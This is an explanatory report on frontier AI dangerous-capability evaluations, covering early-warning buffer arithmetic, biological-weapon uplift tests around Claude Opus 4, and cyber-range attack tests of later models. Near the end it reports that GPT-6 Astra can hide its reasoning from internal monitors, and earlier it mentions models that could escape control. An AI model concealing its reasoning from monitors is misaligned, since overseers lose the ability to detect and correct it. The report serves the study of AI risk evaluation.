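To convert the sixfold buffer of 2024 into months, we need to know how fast effective compute grows. Suppose that the computing power used for training grows fivefold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and the buffer lasts:

12 × ln(6) / ln(15) = 7.9 months

If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year instead, effective compute grows 30-fold and the buffer lasts 6.3 months.

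The developer can't count on having all of this time, because it doesn't test continuously. Suppose a model scores just below the alert threshold. If the next test comes after another sixfold increase, and the buffer is also sixfold, the model will already be at the critical level when the alarm goes off. With a buffer B, a test interval I and yearly growth G, the notice that a developer can count on is:

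12 × ln(B / I) / ln(G) months

The table applies this to a sixfold buffer.

| Test at every | Notice at 15-fold yearly growth | Notice at 30-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold increase | 0 months | 0 months |
| 4-fold increase | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 3-fold increase | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 2-fold increase | 4.9 months | 3.9 months |

The developer in the first section's example needed 13 weeks to choose and build safeguards. At the slower growth rate, it would have to test at every threefold increase, or about every five months. At the faster rate, even that would not be often enough.

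The 2024 framework set the sixfold distance as a minimum, so its tests might have given more notice than the top row suggests. It also provided for a hold on developing the company's own model while engineers finished the safeguards. A fixed interval matters less if the developer is willing to stop. Without either, the company has to notice that progress has sped up and change its schedule in time.

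### When the precursor gives no warning

This arithmetic assumes that the dangerous ability is a known distance beyond the alert threshold. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can justify that assumption, and they describe two ways the warning can fail.

Early-warning tests can fail if the precursor ability appears first but the gap is smaller than the developer expected, so that the model acquires the dangerous ability before the next test. More frequent tests would help in that case. They wouldn't help if the two abilities appear together, perhaps because both depend on the same underlying improvement. Both abilities may also jump at once without further training if testers discover a better way of prompting or equipping a model after it has passed its early-warning tests.

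In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) break the problem into assumptions a developer would have to defend. The dangerous ability must require the precursor. The tests must measure the precursor properly, with adequate elicitation. The gap must be large enough, and the developer must track everything that improves models, including data and training methods as well as computing power. Barnett and Thiergart accept that some abilities will predictably come before others, since a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they see no rigorous way to show this for the abilities that matter, and there may be too few generations of models before a dangerous one to build a record of accurate forecasts.

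The objection is strongest when the precursor is a different skill from the dangerous one, such as general programming skill used as a warning of hacking skill. It is weaker when the alert threshold is a lower score on tests of the same skill. A model that can carry out a whole attack can presumably carry out most of its steps, so there is little doubt that the precursor is necessary. The gap between the precursor and the danger could still be short, because models may go from completing most of the steps to completing all of them in one generation.

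The consequences of missing a precursor also depend on the kind of harm. If the concern is criminal misuse, a developer that misses the precursor can still discover the danger in pre-deployment tests and decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that these tests may come too late for a model that could escape control, because training it and using it inside the company may already be dangerous. They conclude that regulators should make developers publish and defend their assumptions, and should stop development if the defence is inadequate. Stopping development is a far-reaching demand, given that by their own account no developer can currently solve the problem. The demand to publish the assumptions is easier to accept, and under it Google DeepMind would have had to explain why it chose sixfold.

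### How sensitive the tests must be

Even when a precursor exists, the tests may fail to detect it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a simple mathematical model of this problem. They put danger on a single scale from 0 to 10 and give each set of tests a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which it detects danger that is really there. If a model has true danger y, the threshold is y*, and r is the same all the way between them, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is:

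P(miss) = exp(−r × (y − y*))

One example uses a threshold of 5 and two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce the paper's results. By the time models reach level 10, there is an 8% chance that the less sensitive set has failed to detect that they crossed the threshold, and a negligible chance that the more sensitive set has. If danger rises by one level per period, the average delay before detection is half a period for the more sensitive set and one and a half periods for the less sensitive one.

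Now suppose the evaluators never build good tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 in both sets. The exponent now has two parts, one for the level between 5 and 6 and one for the four levels above it:

- stronger set: exp(−2 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 9%
- weaker set: exp(−0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 4) = 41%

The stronger set still performs well because its good tests extend one level past the threshold. If the threshold itself is in the poorly tested region, both sets miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

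Tests can also underestimate the current danger, because the estimate is only the highest danger they have detected. It is too low by about half a level for the stronger set of tests and two levels for the weaker set. Above level 6, where testing is poor, this bias grows quickly.

For an alert threshold one level below the critical one, the same formula gives the stronger set of tests an 86% chance of triggering an alert before a model reaches the critical level, and the weaker set a 39% chance. For a 95% chance, the stronger set needs a buffer of 1.5 levels and the weaker set needs 6, so a buffer that looks large may be far too small if the tests are poor.

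Bova and colleagues also consider how evaluators should spend a limited budget. Evaluators who test only for dangers close to what current models can do will choose their next tests using estimates that are already too low, and fall further behind. Those who spend everything on tests at the threshold can't see models approaching it, so they may mistake the lack of evidence for safety and cut the budget. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the money between the two and starting early, because a late start means building more tests in less time and with less knowledge of the trend. Competition discourages developers from following this advice, since testing delays releases.

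The model leaves out false alarms and treats danger as one quantity, though an AI system may be excellent at hacking and poor at biology. The paper acknowledges that r is hard to work out from published evaluations. We therefore can't use its numbers to work out how likely Google DeepMind is to miss a crossing, but they suggest what the company would have to estimate to defend the size of its buffer.

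### A precursor that worked

Barnett and Thiergart's doubts would carry less weight if a precursor were shown to reliably predict when an ability will appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows this in very small models for one harmless ability, continuing a repeated pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", the model should predict "B". Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, do this with components called induction heads. Earlier research had shown that a simpler component, which looks back at the previous word or symbol, forms first.

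Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The models acquired the ability after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The precursor appeared a median of 975 steps earlier, with about 15% of the steps to the ability remaining. The models' overall error during training ranked the runs just as accurately, but typically gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within it in all 15 of the others. The same rule, fixed in advance, was right in 10 out of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 out of 10 with a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between precursor and ability, so a fixed number of steps would have failed there. Howe therefore switched to a proportion, forecasting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the precursor's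 step. For example, if the precursor appears at step 5,000, the ability is forecast to appear between steps 5,550 and 6,800. This rule was right in all five runs of a further test.

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained "blocked" models that couldn't acquire the ability, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. In the first language, the precursor never formed in these models. Howe then designed a language in which looking at the previous symbol is useful in itself, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten blocked runs. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the precursor eliminated these false alarms. Howe reports no false alarms in 33 blocked runs with the right choice of signal, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%.

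This is good evidence against the strongest form of the objection, that precursors can't support forecasts at all. It is much weaker evidence about hacking or weapons. Howe chose an ability whose mechanism researchers already understood, and states that most worrying abilities have no known precursor of this kind. Large developers usually train one full-size model at a time, so they have no set of near-identical runs for calibrating a forecast. They also have no blocked versions to reveal false alarms. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing these developers could build, and the method for making them should in principle work at any model size.

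Even a forecast this accurate would leave little time. If a model acquired a dangerous ability on the last day of a 100-day training run, and the same proportion held, the precursor would appear about 16 days earlier. That is long enough to stop the run, but the developer in the earlier example needed 13 weeks to build its safeguards.

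## Help with biological weapons: the 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had ever used. Its tests had not settled whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Experts had recently estimated how much such an ability would raise the risk of an epidemic. Five weeks after the release, a laboratory experiment began to measure how much models of that generation actually helped. The results of the forecast, the tests and the experiment conflict, although all three concern nearly the same models.

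### The expert forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events). The institute asked them how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each with a different AI ability.

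The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a particular written test. For an epidemic that killed exactly 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 a year to 1,500, and a severe epidemic could kill far more people.

The experts also thought that safeguards would work well. In a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if developers kept model weights private and defended against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and if the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The 0.4% is for all these measures together, so it doesn't show what a developer could achieve alone.

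The written test was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Its 279 questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in presenting a newer model's results, points out that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and measures relevant knowledge, which falls far short of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. In the hardest version, the model must select every correct answer to a question and no incorrect ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%.

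Most of the people surveyed thought AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on this test until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio made the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, only months after the forecasts.

Forecasters don't seem to have believed that the risk for 2028 had risen fivefold, although the survey, taken literally, now implied it. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed a different group of 77 people about a similar outbreak, and their median estimate was again 0.3%. The difference in participants may partly explain why the estimate wasn't higher. Another likely reason is that people who expect no model to pass a test until the 2030s imagine that any model that passes it will also be far more capable in other ways. The model that passed, o3, was still limited in other ways.

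*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, bases its estimate on practical skill instead of a test score. If AI raised the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of attack planning also found a significant effect, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which implies roughly two million deaths per additional epidemic. It describes all these forecasts as highly uncertain.

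### Tests that pointed both ways

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic ran all its models before Claude Opus 4 under ASL-2. ASL-3 applies once a model reaches a capability threshold called CBRN-3, named for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. ASL-3 also applies if the company hasn't yet established that a model is far enough below the threshold.

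The *System Card* (2025), which Anthropic published with the model, describes how the company looked for that proof. It tested several versions saved during training, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It used the best score from any version to choose the safety level. This was sensible because different versions were strong in different areas, and an average would have hidden that.

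The test closest to real misuse measured uplift. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released at the same time, gave an uplift of 1.70 times.

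Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that an uplift of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was just within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors. But the groups were so small that the estimate is very uncertain. If the ±13 points given for both averages is a standard deviation, and each group had nine people, a rough 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6. Because that interval extends above 2.8, Anthropic was right not to conclude from this result that the risk was acceptable.

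A more basic problem was that the trial could not have reached the upper limit. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4. The raw gain would have been at most 0.75, below Anthropic's alternative limit of 0.8. The trial could therefore have cleared the model, but it could not have shown a significant risk by the company's own standard.

The table compares the main results with the levels Anthropic used to interpret them.

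| Test | Level for comparison | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant risk from 5× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the danger, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench, a test of general laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

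The long virology tasks gave the strongest sign of danger, since one score was above the 80% mark. The weapons questions suggested less danger, because Claude Opus 4 beat the experts on one question fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier and generally weaker model, though Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. The VCT could no longer help rule out danger, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned Claude Opus 4 for three days and reported substantially higher risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many people.

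Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although its scores of 55% and 64% on the long virology tasks were also too high to rule out the danger. The company relied on the model's lower uplift and on the specialists, who found it similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7. That is a defensible reading of the evidence, but it means that "cannot rule out" was a judgement about the tests as a whole, and another company could have decided differently with the same scores.

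Almost all of this evidence concerned biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and used analysis from the British and American government institutes. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for nuclear and radiological risks and gave Anthropic only summary measures and guidance.

### Acting without an answer

Anthropic announced the decision on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). It said it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It had ruled out only the need for the next level, ASL-4.

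Until then, developers had mostly defended their releases by arguing that their models lacked dangerous abilities. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, written before the decision, quotes a prediction by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". A developer that can no longer argue this has to show that its safeguards would stop people from using the dangerous ability, as Anthropic now did for biological weapons.

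Anthropic could apply the stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in May because it had started early. Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in February, was still well below the threshold but had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to give its next leading model the stronger protections whether or not it had proved them necessary. This gave the engineers up to three months. Waiting for a clear result could have taken much longer, since Anthropic found that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

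The most visible of the new safeguards were classifiers, separate language models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and harmless conversations. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably defeat all of a system's defences. Making a weapon would take help over many conversations, so Anthropic worried much less about someone extracting a single fact that is already easy to find.

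Slower monitoring systems scan for harmful conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays outsiders to report jailbreaks and aims to strengthen the classifiers against new ones within days or weeks. Scientists with a legitimate need can apply through Anthropic-vetted organisations for exemptions from some of the blocking.

All of this would be useless if someone stole the weights, so ASL-3 also added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval. Because the weights are so large, limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems mean that a thief would need a long time to copy them. The standard is meant to protect against criminals, terrorists and ordinary insiders, but not against insiders with direct access to the weights or governments that specifically target Anthropic.

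Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes block legitimate questions. It described the extra computing they required as moderate, and said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

The public learned of the decision on the day of release. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from the same day, reports that TIME magazine published the news before the announcement and then temporarily withdrew the article. The post points out that such policies were voluntary, because the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models. Anthropic published its test results but withheld details of the attacks it considered most likely, to avoid encouraging them.

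### 153 novices in a laboratory

Written plans leave out the hands-on part of the work. In its system card, Anthropic says it is uncertain how much practical laboratory skill matters and how far uplift in a test carries over to the real world. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this question so far.

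Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in the laboratory for four hours each weekday on five tasks, using a harmless virus. The tasks represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

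The researchers chose their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop such models, was one of the funders. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed it, compared with five people without AI (6.6%).

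The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though even this could have been chance (P = 0.059). People with AI also reached that goal about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished the sequence, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true effect is positive. This estimate is less trustworthy than the main comparison because the researchers chose the analysis after learning how few people had succeeded. But they selected the model by how well it predicted data left out of the fitting,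 and the alternative models gave broadly similar pooled results.

The figure of 1.42 is for a single task. If three tasks were independent and each was 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole sequence would be 2.9 times as likely to succeed. Multiplying this way would exaggerate the effect, because the researchers' model gives only 1.32 for completing the core sequence.

### What so few successes can show

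A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect that difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected. At a base rate of 6.6%, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean that 12.4% of the AI group finished. For a tripling of the odds, or 17.5% finishing, the power was 73%.

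The result is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit. If AI had doubled everyone's chance of success, we would expect about six of the nine people who finished to come from the AI group, but four or fewer would still come from it about one time in seven.

The trial is more informative about the absolute difference in success rates. The AI group's rate was 1.4 percentage points lower, and a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. The bioterrorism estimate of 10,000 deaths a year was based on a 10-point increase in the share of undergraduates able to synthesise a dangerous pathogen. Synthesising one is harder than the trial's tasks, which the organisers had simplified and separated from one another. So the models of mid-2025 probably didn't give novices nearly that much help, at least within eight weeks.

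Eight weeks is a limitation, since a determined attacker could keep trying for a year. The participants also had only four hours of training in how to use AI and could not study outside the sessions. But they had a ready-made laboratory and didn't have to connect the steps. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

### Why test scores didn't carry over

By April 2025, o3 was answering virology questions as well as a top team of specialists. That summer, novices with access to o3 and several other leading models finished the core tasks no more often than novices without them. But AI appears to help with tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study by researchers from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, reports that people with limited training could perform at or above expert level with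 AI.

Hong and colleagues suggest that part of the difference comes from who asks the questions. Experts write benchmark questions, using the correct terms and including the relevant facts. A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice the problem, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. On the most technical task, the models often gave wrong answers, and the participants could not easily tell. Much of the VCT depends on images, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded one.

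The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because a video shows how to do something by hand. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

People who used the models more didn't do better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence that using AI more doesn't simply lead to more success, but the evidence is weak because people who were struggling may have asked for help more often.

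Written tests are still useful despite these results. If a model knows too little to answer the questions, it probably can't guide a novice through the work, so a low score is good evidence of safety. A high score shows only that lack of knowledge is no longer an obstacle. Once every new model scores highly, the developer needs a different test. *Beam Model Technical Report* still reported VCT results in November 2026, for the 107 questions without images, alongside a newer test about pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

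### How the forecasters reacted

The second group of forecasters, made up of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, had also forecast the result of the laboratory trial. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports median forecasts of 12% success with the internet and 27% with AI. The virologists were the furthest off, forecasting 30% and 40%. The superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, but they still expected AI to double the success rate.

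Experts in the first survey expected AI to take much longer to pass a virology test than it did, while those in the second overestimated how much AI would help in a laboratory. Experts therefore don't always underestimate the danger, as the first error alone might suggest. The second error suggests that they had expected test scores and practical help to rise together.

After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This is a reasonable response to one trial with low power, especially since much of the risk, including accidents such as leaks from professional laboratories, doesn't depend on AI-assisted novices.

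Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about future trials. The forecasters' median estimate of the risk would rise to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. But their median prediction for the AI group was only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so it is unknown whether these forecasts are again too cautious. The newer models score much higher on almost every benchmark, but this kind of evidence misled forecasters in 2025.

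### The thresholds of 2026

Anthropic's current policy has separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and is roughly equivalent to the 2025 threshold. CB-2 covers novel weapons, which could be much worse.

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had stopped claiming that its best models were below the lower threshold. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had probably crossed CB-1. It also explains that the policy adopted in February 2026 relies less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

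The debate has therefore moved to CB-2, where the same difficulty has arisen. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on the wording, which Anthropic had recently changed in what it calls a clarification. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier text described helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new text requires that the model be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon.

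The new wording looks like a higher bar, because a model could save an expert team months of work without being able to replace the best specialist in the field. The change appeared with the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, less than two weeks before the release of Mythos 5, for which the judgement was close. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, but an outsider can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have passed under the old wording.

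The evidence for these judgements has also become harder to produce. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, noted that the finding depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The most recent automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026. Expert studies are probably better evidence than another set of multiple-choice questions, but a developer can't repeat them on every version of a model, whereas Anthropic could do so with its 2025 tests.

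### Precaution or overreaction

A critic can argue that the 2025 decision rested on little evidence. The evidence came partly from written plans by a few groups of eight to ten people, all of whom made critical errors, and from tests whose relation to real attacks was unknown. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already described research on AI and biological risk as new, often speculative and limited in its methods. The later laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices who used the same model without classifiers. Meanwhile, the classifiers required extra computing for every user and blocked some biologists' legitimate questions.

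The critic can add that a policy of acting whenever danger can't be ruled out can only lead to more precautions. As models improve, the tests become too easy for them, so the developer will be able to rule out less and less, whatever happens to the real risk.

Defenders of the decision can reply that it has to be judged on what Anthropic knew in May 2025. Its specialists had noticed a qualitative change, one test result was above the danger mark, and the laboratory trial had not begun. The classifiers covered a narrow subject and could be switched off. If Anthropic had released the model without them and later found it dangerous, it could have added them then, but it couldn't have taken back what attackers had already learned.

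The size of the possible harm also matters, as it did for the delayed release in the first section. The estimated damage is $120 billion a year. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that a model like Claude Opus 4 had a 2% chance of creating the situation behind that estimate, and that one company's safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the damage because attackers could switch to a competitor's model. The safeguards would then be worth $240 million a year. At a 0.2% chance they would be worth $24 million a year, and whether they were justified would depend on their cost.

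The precautionary reading is stronger for May 2025. The trial has since made it less likely that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous in a novice's hands, but that doesn't mean the work was wasted. Within a year, Anthropic had models that it believed had probably crossed the corresponding threshold, and by then it had been improving its classifiers in daily use.

The critic's point about a one-way policy is harder to answer. Anthropic left open removing the protections, but it didn't say what result would persuade it to do so. A laboratory trial with a success rate agreed in advance could provide such a result, if it were large enough to detect a modest effect. It would also have to be much faster than the experiment by Hong and colleagues, which they finished in August 2025 and published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

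## Cyber attack capability: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Testers can measure a model's hacking ability more quickly than its ability to help with biological weapons, because they can build a copy of the target in software and let the model attack it for days without endangering anyone. In 2026, UK AISI tested successive generations of models on simulated company networks. Before April, no publicly released model had got all the way through the simpler of its two main networks. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into a much harder one in every run they finished.

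### A whole network as a test

The "capture the flag" exercises in the first section test one skill at a time, and they have become too easy for the best models. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced on 7 April 2026, solved expert-level exercises 73% of the time. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. But a real attack takes dozens of steps across many machines, and failing at one step can make the later ones impossible.

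A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute first adapted public exercises, then built its own ranges because the exercises were too simple and rarely included defensive monitoring. The institute's ranges have a realistic layout, mixed operating systems and sometimes defensive software.

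The model starts on a machine that the testers control, with hacking tools and a goal such as taking over the research department's computers. It issues commands one at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, until it reaches the goal or uses up its allowance of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). If the testers set up a route to the goal in advance, they can divide it into steps and see how far each failed run got. They repeat the attack several times because the model may make different choices each time.

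UK AISI usually switches off the developer's safeguards, so the result applies to an attacker who has stolen the weights or bypassed the safeguards, not to an ordinary customer. Unless the testers add defenders, nobody responds to the intrusion, so a model can set off alarms without consequence.

### The Last Ones

UK AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

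These averages imply that Mythos Preview's seven failed runs ended after about 18 steps on average, not much further than a typical run of the older model. Most of its lead came from the three runs that completed every step. Its results were still improving when the token budget ran out, so a larger budget would probably have helped.

*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a later version finished in 6 of 10 runs in May. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 runs. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network.

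A long chain of steps makes the final score very sensitive to small improvements. If every step succeeded with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing would be:

P(finish) = p^32

A model with a 90% chance of success at each step would finish 3% of its runs, and one with a 95% chance would finish 19%. It would need 96.3% per step to finish 30% of its runs, and 98.4% to finish 60%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry. But they suggest that a modest gain in skill could double the number of completed attacks, and that a model that never finishes may be closer to finishing than its score suggests.

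### What ten runs can establish

Three successes in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. At a rate of 7%, a model would succeed three or more times in ten only about 3% of the time. At 65%, it would succeed three or fewer times about as rarely.

For the newer version, 6 completions in 10 attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with the range for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower also suggests that the newer version was stronger, but the results on The Last Ones alone don't show that it was twice as good.

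The uncertainty matters because an attacker may have more than one try. Over five independent attempts, a 7% success rate gives a 30% chance of at least one success, and a 65% rate makes at least one almost certain. Repeated attempts against a single defended company wouldn't be independent, because the first failure might alert its security staff. If the attacker instead tried a different poorly defended company each time, a failure at one wouldn't alert the next.

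More runs would narrow the range only for this network. Ten attacks on one simulated company are still a sample of one company.

### Anthropic's head start for defenders

Anthropic gave some of the world's largest technology companies access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing, but didn't offer it to the public. This was so that the companies could fix the weaknesses the model found before attackers had a similar one. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* describes the programme and the British government's reaction. On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, the business secretary, Liz Kendall, cited UK AISI's tests in an open letter urging business leaders to discuss cyber risks at board level.

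Defenders' head start depended on how quickly other developers caught up. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that by mid-May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's ranges. So defenders had roughly five weeks before a competitor's model reached the same milestone, and perhaps longer before criminals could use that ability, because GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards. Five weeks is useful to a software company looking for its own bugs, but it leaves little time for the thousands of customers who then have to install the fixes.

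From its April result, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It also warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for hacking in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) summarizes Critical as the ability to find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing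 each step. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach High, and also during development for those that reach Critical.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Anthropic had used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI settled the question faster than Anthropic had, designating Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, and began the release two days later.

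Anyone outside the company who started preparing on 7 August therefore had 27 days, less than a third of the 13 weeks that the developer in the first section needed. The announcement was still useful because it came before the release and before OpenAI was sure.

For a Critical model, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of the model's tool use. It also monitors the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and runs a behaviour test that Astra must pass before staff can use it. Written reasoning may be a weak source of warning, though. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors.

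At release, customers could use Astra for defensive work such as checking code for security flaws, but OpenAI blocked them from using it to create working attacks. OpenAI planned to give trusted users more access through a programme called Daybreak. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

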